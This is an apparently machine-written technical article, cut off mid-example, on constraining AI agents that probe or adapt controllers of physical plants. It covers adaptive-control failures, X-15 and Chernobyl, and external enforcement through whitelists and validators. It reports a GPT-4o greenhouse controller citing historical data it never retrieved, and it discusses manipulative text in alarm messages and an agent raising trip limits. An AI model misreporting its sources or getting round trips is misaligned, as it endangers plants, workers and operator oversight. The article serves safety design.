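# Safety constraints on active experimentation by AI controllers of physical systems

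## Why would an AI controller experiment on the system it runs?

Control engineers make a physical system, such as a chemical reactor, a power grid or an aircraft, behave as its operators want by measuring it and adjusting its inputs. They call the system the plant, and the rule that turns measurements into commands the controller. An AI system can act as a supervisory agent that changes the controllers' targets or settings, selects among controllers, or orders experiments on the plant. Experiments disturb equipment while it is in use, but engineers accept this because they often cannot get the information they need any other way.

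A heated tank illustrates the problem. Liquid flows through the tank, where an electric heater warms it and a thermometer measures its temperature. The operators want the liquid at 80 °C, the setpoint, and an alarm sounds at 86 °C. The controller compares each reading with the setpoint and raises the heater power when the liquid is too cool. Using measurements to adjust the input in this way is called feedback. The tank's gain is how much the temperature eventually rises for each extra kilowatt of heater power. Nobody knows it exactly, but it is between 1 and 3 °C. An extra 2 kW could therefore raise the temperature from 80 °C to only 82 °C, or to 86 °C, enough to set off the alarm.

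Estimating the gain from data is a simple example of identification, which means building or updating a mathematical model of the plant. Re-identification means repeating this during operation, and the tank may need it often because scale on the heating element changes the gain. *Identification in Dynamic Networks* (2017) describes identification as a well-developed technology whose data typically come from dedicated plant tests.

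### What routine records leave out

The easiest data to collect are the plant's ordinary operating records, but for the tank they can be useless. Suppose the true gain is 2 °C per kilowatt and the controller adds 1.5 kW for every degree below 80 °C. Cold feed arrives that would cool the tank by 2 °C without extra heating. The controller adds 0.75 kW, which offsets 1.5 of the 2 degrees, and the temperature settles at 79.5 °C. After many such days, an analyst who plots settled temperature against power finds that temperature falls by 0.67 °C for each extra kilowatt, even though heating raises it. That slope is minus one divided by 1.5, the controller's own setting, and it would be the same if the true gain were 1 or 3. A better controller that brings the temperature all the way back to 80 °C produces a flat line, which doesn't reveal the gain either.

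Real plants produce the same reversal. *Data Quality Over Quantity* (2022) describes a distillation column whose operators can purify the product by increasing the reflux, the condensed liquid that returns to the top of the column. The records showed a negative correlation between reflux and purity because the operators and the controller both raised the reflux whenever purity fell. Long quiet periods cause a separate problem. In an oil-well study in *A Bird's Eye View of Nonlinear System Identification* (2019), the process was in steady state for most of its history, so the analysts had to search for stretches that showed its dynamics. The model they fitted to one such stretch failed at lower pressures.

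Some changes don't show up in routine data. A tank with a spare heater gives the same readings whether or not the spare has burned out, until somebody turns it on. *Diagnose, Recover, Certify* (Nguyen and Huynh, 2026) defines such a change as one where the healthy and the damaged plant produce the same probability distribution of measurements under the current way of operating. Collecting more of the same data therefore can't reveal the damage.

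A controller does not always need to probe the system. *Recursive Experiment Design for Closed-Loop Identification of ARMAX Systems* (Hu, Zachariah and colleagues, 2025) proves that a loop with a constant setpoint and no added signal can still be informative enough if the controller is complex enough, or the delay long enough, relative to the plant model. Random disturbances then supply the variation. The proof covers linear plants under a known linear controller. An engineer can compute a number, γ, from the delay and the sizes of the controller and plant models, and if γ is negative, no probe is necessary.

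### Persistent excitation

A probe is a deliberate change to a system's input, made at least partly to learn from the response. The amount of probing needed depends on persistent excitation, the condition that the input varies in enough ways, and for long enough, for the data to determine all the model's parameters.

The tank shows why richness is part of the definition. Let $b$ be the temperature without extra heat and $\theta$ the gain, both unknown, so that a settled reading at extra power $u_k$ is

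$$y_k = b + \theta u_k + e_k,$$

where $e_k$ is measurement error. If the heater runs steadily at 1 kW extra and the thermometer shows 82 °C, then $b=80$ with $\theta=2$ fits the data, and so does $b=81$ with $\theta=1$. Ten thousand more readings at the same power would not separate them. To turn this into a test, collect the multipliers of the two unknowns in a vector $\varphi_k=(1,u_k)^\top$ and add up its products over every window of $N$ readings. The input is persistently exciting if some constant $c>0$ satisfies

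$$\sum_{k=t+1}^{t+N}\varphi_k\varphi_k^\top=\begin{pmatrix}N&\sum u_k\\ \sum u_k&\sum u_k^2\end{pmatrix}\succeq cI\quad\text{for every } t.$$

The symbol $\succeq cI$ means that the matrix's smallest eigenvalue is at least $c$, so no combination of the unknowns can change without visibly affecting the readings. Ten readings at 1 kW make all four entries 10, so the smallest eigenvalue is zero and the test fails. Five readings at 0 kW and five at 1 kW give entries of 10, 5, 5 and 5, and a smallest eigenvalue of about 1.9.

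Naveed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory Planning for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration*, write the same condition as an integral over time. They also define a weaker condition, finite excitation, which requires informative data from a finite number of stored windows instead of every window. That is enough when parameters stay constant, as they assume, but a controller has to keep probing a heater that slowly accumulates scale.

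Hu and colleagues apply the idea to the probing signal alone. A signal is persistently exciting of order $n$ if the average matrix of products of its last $n$ values is positive definite. A constant signal has order 1 and a single sine wave has order 2. They show that when γ is zero or more, a bounded, discrete-valued probe of order above γ makes the data informative enough. To meet this condition, the controller has to vary the input enough without raising the temperature to the 86 °C alarm.

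### Watching, probing and stopping for a test

Passive learning updates the model from whatever data normal operation produces. It adds no disturbance and inherits every weakness of routine records.

Alternatively, the controller can keep the feedback running and add a probe signal. *Adaptive Control* (2024) shows that the signal can be added at the setpoint or at the controller's output. For the tank, this means raising the setpoint from 80 °C to 81 °C, or adding 1 kW to the power the controller has computed. With the numbers used above, the added kilowatt raises the temperature by 0.5 °C instead of 2 °C, because the feedback lowers the computed power by 0.75 kW. The net change of 0.25 kW disturbs the tank less but also provides less information.

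Engineers choose where to apply a test signal partly for safety. *A Learning-based Model Predictive Control Scheme with Application to Temperature Control Units* (2024) describes an experiment in which an ordinary feedback controller ran real equipment while its setpoint moved in chosen steps for a little over three and a quarter hours. *MIMO and Multi-Group Comparison Problem in Process Control* (2026) applied a small signal, which switched between two values in a random-looking order, to the purge gas setpoint in a simulated chemical plant. It used purge gas because changing the reactor temperature risked thermal runaway, in which heat speeds up a reaction that then releases more heat.

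The most disruptive choice is to suspend normal control for a test. *The Milieu, Science & Logic of Feedback Control* (Bitmead, 2025) describes a case from an Australian sugar mill in the 1990s. One controller held the level of cane in a feed chute by changing the mill's speed. Another held the mill's torque by moving a flap below the chute. Models fitted to probing data kept showing that the flap had almost no effect on torque, which contradicted years of experience. To check, the engineers removed the feedback and moved the flap in a single step. The torque did not change appreciably, but the chute steadily filled. After about eight minutes, they restored the feedback because the level was close to its upper limit.

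Experiments at the same mill show that a probe's value depends on which controller is running at the time. The engineers first probed under the old, slow controllers, with signals as large as 30% of full scale on speed and 20% on the flap. A new controller built on those data performed poorly because the model was accurate only for slow changes. The engineers then probed again under a faster controller, which led to the design that the mill accepted. Bitmead concludes that collecting informative data worsens control performance while the experiment runs, though nobody measured how much juice the mill lost.

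### Dual control

The Soviet control theorist A. A. Feldbaum described the conflict in general form in *Dual control theory. I* (1960), which introduced the idea of dual control and posed the problem of designing a statistically optimal dual controller. An input to an uncertain plant both steers the plant and affects what the next measurement will reveal. Bernhardsson and Åström write in their lecture slides, *Adaptive Control*, that control should be "directing as well as investigating".

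The tank makes the conflict visible in one line. Suppose now that the temperature without extra heat is known to be 80 °C, so that only the gain is uncertain. Wang, Li and Hjalmarsson (2026), in *Dynamic Programming for A Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem*, study this problem with the model $y=u\theta+e$. If $P$ is the variance of the current belief about the gain and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the measurement error, their update for a single unknown reduces to

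$$P_{\text{new}}=\frac{\sigma^2P}{\sigma^2+u^2P}.$$

An input of $u=0$ holds the tank at exactly 80 °C, but the controller learns nothing about how much each kilowatt changes the temperature. If its best guess is 2 °C per kilowatt with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the thermometer has a standard error of 0.5 °C, a 1 kW step cuts that standard deviation to 0.35. A 2 kW step cuts it to 0.22 but could set off the alarm.

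Uncertainty about the gain can also be a reason to act less, which is called caution. *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information* (Bar-Shalom and Tse, 1976) separated caution from probing in a simulated two-step problem where the controller tries to bring a drifting quantity back to zero. In one case the average guess for the input's gain was −0.5. A controller that treated the guess as exact began with an input of 5.30, but the best first input was 2.46, which lowered the average loss from 17.2 to 12.5. In another case, only the average guess differed, at zero. The controller that treated it as exact did nothing, since the input seemed to have no effect, and its average loss was 24.1. The best first input was 1.67, which lowered the average loss to 17.6, so probing was worthwhile. Caution outweighed probing in the other six of the paper's seven cases, so uncertainty alone does not justify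 an experiment. But a controller that is cautious and does not probe risks what DTU Compute's *Stochastic Adaptive Control* (2025) calls turn-off, in which it acts less, learns less and becomes more uncertain.

Recent work finds that optimal controllers probe only under certain conditions. In a numerical example by Wang and colleagues, the best input was larger than the one chosen without regard to learning, but only where the estimated gain was small and its uncertainty large. *Minimax optimal dual control* (Rantzer, 2026) derives a controller that guards against the worst case and randomises its input only while data are insufficient. In the paper's simulation of an unstable system, the controller stayed inactive for three steps, randomised a single input and quickly learned the unknown parameters.

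Such exact answers are rare. *Optimistic Online LQR via Intrinsic Rewards* (2026) notes that the optimal dual controller is intractable in general, and that running a near-optimal controller does not supply enough information to find the optimal one. More importantly for safety, dual control usually minimises an average cost, and Naveed and colleagues point out that such methods do not generally include safety constraints. A controller that minimises an average cost could therefore exceed 86 °C occasionally if doing so yielded enough information.

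### Safe sets, backup controllers and Lyapunov functions

A hard limit calls for a different kind of reasoning. The safe set contains the plant states from which the controller can respect the safety limits from now on. A reading below 86 °C does not by itself put the tank in this set, because the heating element stores heat. If $T$ is the temperature and $r$ the further rise that the stored heat will cause after the power goes off, then

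$$S=\{(T,r): T+r<86\}.$$

At 85 °C with $r=2$ the alarm is still silent, but switching off the heater can no longer prevent it.

A backup controller is a trusted controller that can keep the plant inside the safe set when a probe meets a refusal or has to stop. For the tank it might simply cut the extra heat. Writing $x$ for the state of the plant and $\pi_B$ for the backup controller, the requirement is

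$$x(t_0)\in S,\quad u=\pi_B(x)\ \Longrightarrow\ x(t)\in S\ \text{ for all } t\ge t_0.$$

The safety guarantee must hold for every gain from 1 to 3 and every disturbance the designers allow for. *A Formal gatekeeper Framework for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* (Naveed, Agrawal and Panagou, 2025) meets a version of this requirement for a four-rotor drone by surrounding a fallback path with a tube wide enough for all permitted parameters and disturbances. The method was tested in simulation, and its guarantee lasts until the end of the flight, whereas a chemical plant's operation has no comparable endpoint.

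Engineers often prove claims of this kind with a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that is zero at the resting state $x^*$, positive everywhere else, and falls as the plant settles:

$$V(x_{k+1})<V(x_k)\quad\text{whenever } x_k\ne x^*.$$

If stored heat is negligible, the squared temperature error, $V=(T-80)^2$, can serve as a Lyapunov function for the tank. A controller that halves the temperature error every ten minutes cuts $V$ to a quarter in that time. Since $V$ never rises, a tank that starts between 74 and 86 °C, where $V$ is below 36, stays in that range. Probing deliberately raises $V$, so the proof must then also bound the increase.

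### What the agent does, and where limits can act

Learned agents can take different roles in this loop. One that chooses the inputs sets the heater power itself, so any of its actions may be an experiment, and a mistake reaches the plant immediately.

An agent that re-identifies the plant supplies the model that other software uses to compute the inputs. Its mistakes affect the plant later, when the controller relies on a wrong gain. Naveed and colleagues limit this risk by keeping every parameter value that the data have not ruled out. If 1 kW raises the tank's temperature by 2.2 °C and the error is at most 0.5 °C, the gain is between 1.7 and 2.7 °C per kW, and the planner must allow for every value in that range.

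An agent that selects controllers chooses which existing rule sets the inputs, perhaps a fast one for a gain near 1 and a gentle one for a gain near 3. *Output Feedback Minimax Adaptive Control* (2024) describes supervisors that choose by comparing models with the data, and others that disqualify controllers that break their performance guarantees. It also warns that switching can cause instability even when every option is stable on its own.

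One system may combine these roles. Nguyen and Huynh's method, tested in simulators, picks diagnostic probes from a fixed library. It estimates which actuator (a device, such as a heater or valve, that acts on the controlled system) has weakened and by how much, then corrects the control policy to match. If its lower estimate of performance falls below a threshold, a fallback takes over. The method assumes that at most one mechanism has changed.

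Four kinds of limit can be imposed on the agent from outside. A tool whitelist sets which operations the agent may call and the range allowed for each. For the tank, it might permit setpoints from 78 to 82 °C and no direct access to the heater. A safety filter checks each proposed action against the present state. It would allow a 1 kW step at 80 °C but block the same step at 84 °C, where a gain of 3 would carry the tank past the alarm. An experiment budget caps the total disturbance, time, wear, cost or risk, since fifty individually harmless steps can together spoil a day's product. A dwell time keeps each controller in charge for a minimum period before the agent may replace it, so that the disturbance from the last change can die away.

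## What has gone wrong when controllers adapted or plants were tested?

An adaptive controller changes its own settings using data from the plant it is running. Two failures that researchers analysed in the 1980s show how such a controller can drift towards instability while its readings look normal. Human decisions, faulty equipment and emergency stops that did not work contributed to two fatal accidents: the loss of an X-15 rocket aircraft in 1967 and the Chernobyl explosion in 1986. None of the four cases involved a learned agent, but an AI controller that adapts or experiments would face the same hazards.

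### Bursting

Brian Anderson's *Adaptive systems, lack of persistency of excitation and bursting phenomena* (1985) describes bursting, in which a plant runs quietly for a long time, breaks into violent oscillation, then settles down again.

A simplified version of the heated tank shows how this can happen. Let $x_k$ be the temperature error, measured from 80 °C every ten minutes, and $u_k$ the extra heater power. Half of any error remains after ten minutes, and each extra kilowatt adds $b=1$ °C in that time:

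$$x_{k+1}=0.5x_k+bu_k+d.$$

A kilowatt left on still raises the temperature by 2 °C in the end, as before. The term $d=-0.1$ is a small heat loss that the controller's model leaves out. The controller does not know $b$, so it uses an estimate $\hat b_k$ to choose the power that should remove the whole error in one step. It then compares the next reading with its prediction and corrects the estimate:

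$$u_k=-\frac{0.5}{\hat b_k}x_k,\qquad \hat b_{k+1}=\hat b_k+\mu u_k e_k.$$

Here $e_k$ is the reading minus the prediction, and the small positive number $\mu$ sets the speed of adaptation. The cycle has four stages:

1. With a correct estimate of 1, the tank settles at 79.9 °C and the heater adds a steady 0.05 kW. Because the power hardly varies, the data cannot distinguish a heat loss from a weak heater.
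2. Every reading is slightly below the prediction, so the update rule lowers $\hat b$. The controller then reacts more strongly to errors, which brings the tank closer to its setpoint. When $\hat b$ reaches 0.4, the temperature is about 79.94 °C, and an operator would think that control had improved.
3. Once $\hat b$ falls below one third, the controller overcorrects by more than the original error. At 0.3, a 1 °C error becomes about 1.17 °C in the opposite direction ten minutes later, and the swings grow.
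4. The large swings in power finally reveal how strong the heater is. The update rule raises $\hat b$, the oscillation dies out, and the drift can begin again.

Nothing in the update rule keeps the swings below the 86 °C alarm. Other update rules can have the same problem. *Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms* (Tsakalis, 1997) constructs a bursting scenario for a wide class of estimation algorithms that lack sufficient excitation, and derives a lower bound on their worst-case error.

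A ban on all probing can therefore be unsafe if the controller keeps adapting. Switching an extra 0.5 kW on and off would reveal the heater's strength, because the heat loss stays the same while the power changes. Freezing the estimate at 1 would also prevent the burst, leaving the tank at 79.9 °C as long as the heater did not change.

### Stability proofs that left out fast dynamics

By the end of the 1970s, theorists had proved that several adaptive controllers were stable. These proofs all assumed that the designer knew the plant's relative degree, which is the number of poles minus the number of zeros in its model and determines how the plant responds to fast signals. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) challenged this assumption in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*. Real plants always have some fast behaviour that a practical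 model omits, such as the lag of a valve or the flexing of a structure.

Their main example was

$$y=\frac{2}{s+1}\cdot\frac{229}{s^2+30s+229}\,u,$$

where $s$ stands for differentiation with respect to time. The first factor is the plant as the designer models it, with a gain of 2 and a response time of about a second. The second factor is the neglected part, which reacts about fifteen times faster and has almost no effect on slow signals.

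The controller computes $u=k_r r+k_y y$ from a reference signal $r$ and the measured output $y$, and adapts the settings $k_r$ and $k_y$ to make the plant follow a chosen model. Each setting changes at a rate proportional to the tracking error multiplied by the signal that the setting acts on. If the error and that signal contain the same frequency $\omega$, their product doesn't average out:

$$\int_0^t a\sin(\omega\tau+\phi)\,c\sin(\omega\tau)\,d\tau=\tfrac12 ac\,t\cos\phi+\text{bounded terms}.$$

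Unless $\cos\phi$ is zero, the setting drifts as long as the error persists. If $k_y$ drifts below about −17, the real loop becomes unstable. The simplified model lacks this lower limit because it omits the fast factor, so in that model any fixed $k_y$ below 0.5 gives a stable loop.

A separate danger is that a sine-wave input at 16.1 radians per second makes the adaptation reinforce the error that it should remove. With the starting settings, $k_r=1.14$ and $k_y=-0.65$, the denominator of the loop's response is $s^3+31s^2+259s+527$. For a sine wave of frequency $\omega$, $s=j\omega$ and the denominator's imaginary part is $\omega(259-\omega^2)$. This is zero at $\omega=\sqrt{259}\approx16.1$, where the real part is negative, so the output moves in exactly the opposite direction to the input.

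Rohrs and colleagues tested both mechanisms in simulation:

| Reference signal | Disturbance added to the output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $0.3+1.85\sin16.1t$ | None | Output and settings grow until the loop becomes unstable |
| $0.3+2.0\sin8t$ | None | No instability observed |
| 2.0 | $0.5\sin16.1t$ | Unstable |
| 2.0 | $0.5\sin8t$ | Output appears to settle, but $k_y$ drifts until the loop becomes unstable |
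| 0 | Constant 3.0 | Output holds a steady error for a long time, then becomes unstable |

The signal that caused the instability in the first row, a constant plus a sine wave, is rich enough to identify two settings. Persistent excitation therefore does not guarantee safety, because an informative probe can still act at a frequency where the model is wrong. *Interactions Between Excitation and Unmodeled Dynamics in Adaptive Control* (1984) found that persistent excitation plays a major role when disturbances interact with neglected dynamics.

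The results also make a trial run without instability weaker evidence that the system will remain stable. The time to instability varies inversely with the square of the disturbance that remains at the output, so halving the disturbance quadruples that time.

Rohrs and colleagues concluded that existing adaptive algorithms were not a serious practical option, which was too broad. They had also needed to correct simulation errors that other researchers had pointed out in their 1982 conference paper. In *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution* (2005), Anderson treats the counterexample as one of several failures that the field needed to explain and remedy, and describes it as an attempt to disqualify all adaptive control.

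Engineers now commonly modify the update rule in one of four ways. A dead zone stops the updates while the error is small enough to be caused by ordinary disturbances, which requires a reliable bound on those disturbances. Projection keeps each setting within a fixed range. In the example, a floor of −10 on $k_y$ would stop the slow drift before it reached −17, but choosing that floor requires knowing about the fast dynamics. The floor may not help at 16.1 radians per second, where the simulated loop became unstable with settings well inside the range that was stable according to the linear analysis.

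Leakage continually pulls each setting back towards a trusted value $k_0$. If the error would otherwise push the setting at an average rate $q$, and the pull is $\sigma(k-k_0)$, the drift stops at $k=k_0+q/\sigma$. But leakage also pulls the setting away from a correct value that good data support.

Slower adaptation gives operators more time to notice a drift, but it may not prevent one. Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985) found that small neglected time constants can make the slow adaptation process itself unstable.

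### The X-15 accident

The X-15 flew from dense air, where its tail surfaces were powerful, to the edge of space, where they had almost no effect. One of the three aircraft carried the MH-96, an adaptive system that changed its gain, or how strongly it moved the control surfaces in response to an error. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains that the MH-96 raised its gain until the control loop began to oscillate, then adjusted the gain to keep the oscillation below a preset size. In effect, the system experimented on the aircraft throughout the flight, using the start of instability to set its gain.

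This worked well for most of the system's 65 flights. The aircraft responded in nearly the same way across almost all aerodynamic conditions, and the designers did not need precise aerodynamic data in advance. But NASA found that pilot commands and stray signals could lower the gain at the wrong times, and that the gain sometimes rose past the critical value, after which the aircraft's motions grew.

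On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams took this aircraft on a high-altitude research flight. Barshi, Statler and Orr trace the accident to a wingtip experiment in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. The experiment's motor began arcing a minute after launch, which disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes. Managers had not required environmental testing of the equipment because they did not consider it critical to flight. Malfunction lights came on, and Adams reported that he had lost the dampers that steadied the aircraft in pitch and roll. Ground control acknowledged the warnings but continued the mission and told him his heading was "real good".

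The aircraft was in fact turning sideways, and it entered a spin at about five times the speed of sound. Adams came out of the spin after three turns, in an upside-down dive. Seven seconds later, the MH-96 went into a limit cycle, a self-sustaining oscillation that moved the control surfaces as far and as fast as they could go. The system had raised its gains to their maximum at high altitude to make up for the thin air, and it needed to lower them as the aircraft descended. According to NASA's biography *Michael J. Adams*, the oscillation prevented the gain changer from reducing the pitch gain as needed. The aircraft broke up 17 seconds after the limit cycle began, killing Adams.

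Investigators have disagreed about the other causes. The original accident board blamed distraction, a misread instrument and possibly vertigo for Adams's failure to notice the wrong heading, and said that the MH-96 then caused the break-up. NASA reopened the case decades later in Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*. Barshi and colleagues, two of whom were NASA specialists on that review, found no evidence that disorientation had impaired Adams during the climb or the experimental manoeuvres. They put more weight on the untested equipment, a display that used one instrument in two modes, and ground control's failure to abort. An abort would very likely have made the flight recoverable. They also concluded that Adams had forgotten to disengage the MH-96 when he switched to manual control, and that disengaging it would probably have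 prevented the limit cycle.

A simulation gives some support for blaming the control design. In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15 Program* (2008), Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky simulated the aircraft and the MH-96, and made one tail surface 80% less effective. The simulation reproduced the heading drift, dive and limit cycle, while a modern adaptive controller completed the manoeuvre. The paper also claims that all 200 or so X-15 flights would have ended safely with modern controllers. One assumed fault cannot establish that, particularly as the simulation left out the confusing display and ground control, and reproduced neither the excessive wing-rocking nor Adams's recovery from the spin.

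### The Chernobyl turbine test

The experiment at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986 was a safety test. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Chernobyl* explains that the staff wanted to know whether, after a loss of station power, a slowing turbine could power the cooling pumps until the diesel generators took over.

*The Chernobyl Accident* (INSAG-7), published by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1992, is the most thorough official account of the accident. It revised a 1986 report that had given weight to the Soviet authorities' view that the operating staff were almost entirely to blame. The test plan called for a thermal power of 700 MW, but the power fell to 30 MW during preparations, and the operators could raise it only to 200 MW. They changed the test conditions on the spot and went ahead.

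By then, the reactor was in a state that nobody had analysed for the test. Xenon, a by-product of fission that absorbs neutrons, had built up in the core, and the operators had withdrawn almost all the control rods to compensate. All eight main cooling pumps were running, and the water entering the core was close to boiling. In this state, extra steam strengthened the chain reaction, which produced more heat and then more steam. The operators also lacked a timely reading of how much control the rods still provided, because the computer that calculated it was about 50 metres from the control console and took 10 to 15 minutes per cycle.

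Popular accounts emphasise that the staff had switched off safety systems, but the IAEA found that this mattered less than it had first thought:

- The staff had disabled the emergency core cooling system with the chief engineer's approval, as the test plan required. The IAEA believed that this did not affect the accident, though it criticised them for running the reactor without the system for about 11 hours.
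- Normal procedures required the operators to block the automatic shutdown linked to the turbines at such low power. Leaving it active might only have destroyed the reactor slightly earlier.
- The operators had not reset one protection against low water in the steam separators, but a second level of protection remained active.

The more serious problem was that the emergency shutdown at first increased the reaction in the lower part of the core. Each rod had a graphite section below its neutron-absorbing part, and when the rod was fully withdrawn, 1.25 metres of water lay beneath the graphite. As the rod began to descend, the graphite pushed out this water, which absorbs more neutrons than graphite does. Full insertion took 18 seconds. Staff at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania had discovered the effect in 1983, and the chief design engineer had told other plants about it, but nobody corrected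 the design.

The IAEA considered the shutdown probably decisive, but said nobody knows for certain what started the power surge. It thought the slowing pumps had contributed by allowing more steam to form. Anatoly Dyatlov, the plant's former deputy chief engineer for operations, disputed the pumps' role in Nuclear Engineering International. He argued that coolant flow fell by only 10% over 36 seconds, which the automatic regulator could handle, and that power did not rise. If he was right, the planned disturbance was harmless and the attempt to stop the reactor caused the disaster.

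### The limits these failures call for

To prevent bursting, adaptation should depend on the quality of the data. When the smallest eigenvalue in the persistent-excitation test falls below a threshold, the supervisor can freeze the estimates until normal operation or an approved probe supplies better data. This rule matters most for an agent that is allowed to adapt but not to probe.

The example of Rohrs and colleagues shows that both the frequency of probes and the range of controller settings need limits. Engineers have to base these limits on evidence about the fast dynamics, because a setting of $k_y=-20$ would appear acceptable in the agent's simplified model.

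The X-15 needed a mechanism outside the adaptive system that could switch that system off and hand over to a fixed backup controller. The overloaded pilot had only seventeen seconds to remember to do this. The flight also needed a rule that a malfunction warning ends the experiment, and someone other than the person performing the experiment to enforce it.

The Chernobyl accident shows why a test needs fixed starting conditions and a shutdown procedure that engineers have checked from every state the test could reach. The shutdown rods were the reactor's backup controller, and that night the reactor was already outside the safe set, the states from which the rods could keep it safe. The IAEA recommended that when a test cannot proceed as planned, staff halt it while they evaluate any change through a process prepared in advance. For an AI agent, this means it may cancel an experiment at any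 time but may not change one under way.

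## Which operations should the agent be allowed to call?

An agent will reliably follow a rule such as "cancel the test at any time but never alter it" only if it has a command for cancelling the test and none for altering it. A tool whitelist enforces this limit because software outside the agent refuses every call that is not on the list.

### Five levels of authority

Some operations hand over far more control than others. Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, rank an agent's authority by which parts of the control system it may change while the plant is running. They call this authority agency and distinguish it from autonomy. The tank's ordinary controller is autonomous, because it sets the heater power without help, but it has no agency, because it cannot change its own rule. Their scale has five levels:

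1. The agent runs a fixed control law.
2. It keeps a memory of past data and adapts the controller's parameters.
3. It selects among controllers, tools or goals that the designers supplied.
4. It changes how the components connect, for example by inserting a planner between the sensors and the controller.
5. It rewrites the goals and generates new designs during operation.

Each level includes the powers of the levels below it and adds something that a stability proof must cover. Eslami and Yu therefore propose limiting the speed of adaptation at level 2, enforcing a dwell time at level 3, limiting the rate of reconfiguration at level 4, and making all these changes share one stability margin at level 5. They tested their stability condition only on small simulated systems and acknowledge that its constants may be hard to verify for a language model.

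Their definitions imply the following levels for the operations that an agent might use in an experiment:

| Operation | Level | Effect on the plant |
|---|---|---|
| Read data | 2 | None |
| Fit a model to recorded data | 3 | None until a controller uses the model |
| Run a simulation | 3 | None, apart from delay if the plant has to wait for the result |
| Move a setpoint | 3 from a preset list, 5 if the agent invents the value | Moves the plant to a new operating point |
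| Inject a probe at the actuator | None | Disturbs the plant on purpose |
| Retune a controller | 2 | Changes the response to every later disturbance |
| Replace a controller | 3 from a preset list, 5 if the agent writes a new one | Changes the response and adds a disturbance at the switch |

The levels measure how hard a system is to analyse, not how much harm an operation can do. A simulation ranks above retuning, although only retuning can upset the plant. A probe added directly to the heater power has no level, because it doesn't change the controller, the connections or the goal. Designers therefore have to judge an operation's physical effects separately.

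A whitelist can lower an operation's authority level. Eslami and Yu treat setpoints as part of the goal, so an agent that may send the tank any setpoint has level 5 authority. If it can pick only 78, 79, 80, 81 or 82 °C, it has level 3 authority, and engineers can test all five values in advance.

### What an entry contains

For the tank, the entry for moving the setpoint might look like this:

| Field | Value |
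|---|---|
| Allowed range | 78 to 82 °C |
| Rate and frequency | At most 1 °C per move and one move per hour |
| Required plant state | Temperature within 1 °C of the setpoint for the last 30 minutes, no active alarm, backup controller ready |
| Time limit | Four hours away from 80 °C |
| Automatic stop | Temperature of 84 °C, a thermometer fault or any alarm |
| Return action | Setpoint back to 80 °C; extra heat off if the temperature has reached 84 °C |
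| Who may change the entry | The process engineer, with a second engineer's approval |

These numbers come from the plant's behaviour. Half of any temperature error remains after ten minutes, so less than 2% remains after an hour, when the agent may move the setpoint again. Stopping at 84 °C leaves a 2 °C margin for further warming from heat stored in the element. If that heat can raise the temperature by more than 2 °C, the stop has to be set lower.

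An actuator can still wear when the rate of each movement is limited. *From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework in which language-model agents respond to plant faults. The framework's checking software also limits travel (how far an actuator moves) and duty cycle (the share of time it is on).

The required state prevents an experiment from starting in conditions that nobody has analysed. Software that enforced this field would have blocked the Chernobyl test, because the reactor's power was far below the planned level. The time limit and return action must work without the agent. If the agent's server crashes while the setpoint is 82 °C, a timer in the plant's control system should still bring the tank back to 80 °C.

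The agent may propose a wider range but must not be able to write it into the entry. Engineers should also review the entries when the language model changes. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) warns that providers can change cloud models without notice. It recommends logging the model's exact version with every decision and replaying recorded faults after each update.

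### Why enforcement must lie outside the agent

The simplest way to limit a language model is to write the limits into its instructions, but models do not always follow instructions. Vyas and Mercangöz (2025), in *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, put reminders of physical limits in the prompts and chose settings that favour reproducible answers, but they still list lapses in following instructions among the main failures.

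Such a failure occurred in a test on real equipment. In *Large Language Models for Control*, Rasheed, Ravik and San (2025) used GPT-4o to run a small greenhouse with a 100 W heater and a fan. In one case, they asked it to warm the air from 28.4 to 31.0 °C, guided by the records of an earlier experiment. The database query failed, but the model still chose 75% heater power and turned on the fan, the greenhouse's main means of cooling. It cited "historical data" it had never retrieved. Anyone who read the log could spot the mistake, but by then the model had issued its decision. A range check would have passed both settings because they were within the equipment's range. An outside program could have blocked the command by requiring a successful query first.

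Newer models probably make fewer such mistakes, but there is still reason to enforce limits outside the agent. An agent that reads maintenance notes or alarm messages may encounter text written to manipulate it, which Vyas and colleagues call a credible threat in their tutorial. A manipulated agent may disregard limits that exist only in its instructions. A separate program that compares a number with a range does not read the text, so the text cannot manipulate it. This protection works only if the agent has no other route to the equipment, such as a general-purpose command line on a computer that can reach the controllers.

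The tutorial's central rule is that the language model is never allowed to execute an action. The model proposes an action in a fixed format, and a separate validator accepts or rejects it. After a rejection, the model receives the reason and can try again. If it runs out of retries, an engineered fallback takes over.

Protective trips need stronger separation. A trip is an automatic shutdown that acts when a measurement crosses a hard limit, whatever the controller is doing. If the tank has a separate thermostat that cuts the heater's power at 90 °C, no tool should let the agent raise that limit, bypass the thermostat, reset it after a trip or recalibrate its sensor. Otherwise, a single false belief could defeat several layers of protection. For example, an agent that wrongly concluded that every thermometer was reading 5 °C too high would see good reason to raise both the setpoint and the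 trip limit. In the tutorial, the model can be overridden by interlocks, which block unsafe combinations of actions, and by the plant's dedicated safety systems.

### Why limits on single calls are not enough

A series of permitted actions can break a limit that each action respects on its own. A crane load on a cable about 10 metres long shows how. Let $u$ be the position of the trolley that carries the cable and $y$ the position of the load, both in centimetres from the centre. For small swings,

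$$\ddot y+2\zeta\omega_n\dot y+\omega_n^2y=\omega_n^2u.$$

The natural frequency $\omega_n$ is about 1 radian per second, so a full swing takes about 6.3 seconds. The damping ratio $\zeta$ determines how quickly the swings die out. Here it is 0.05, which is light damping.

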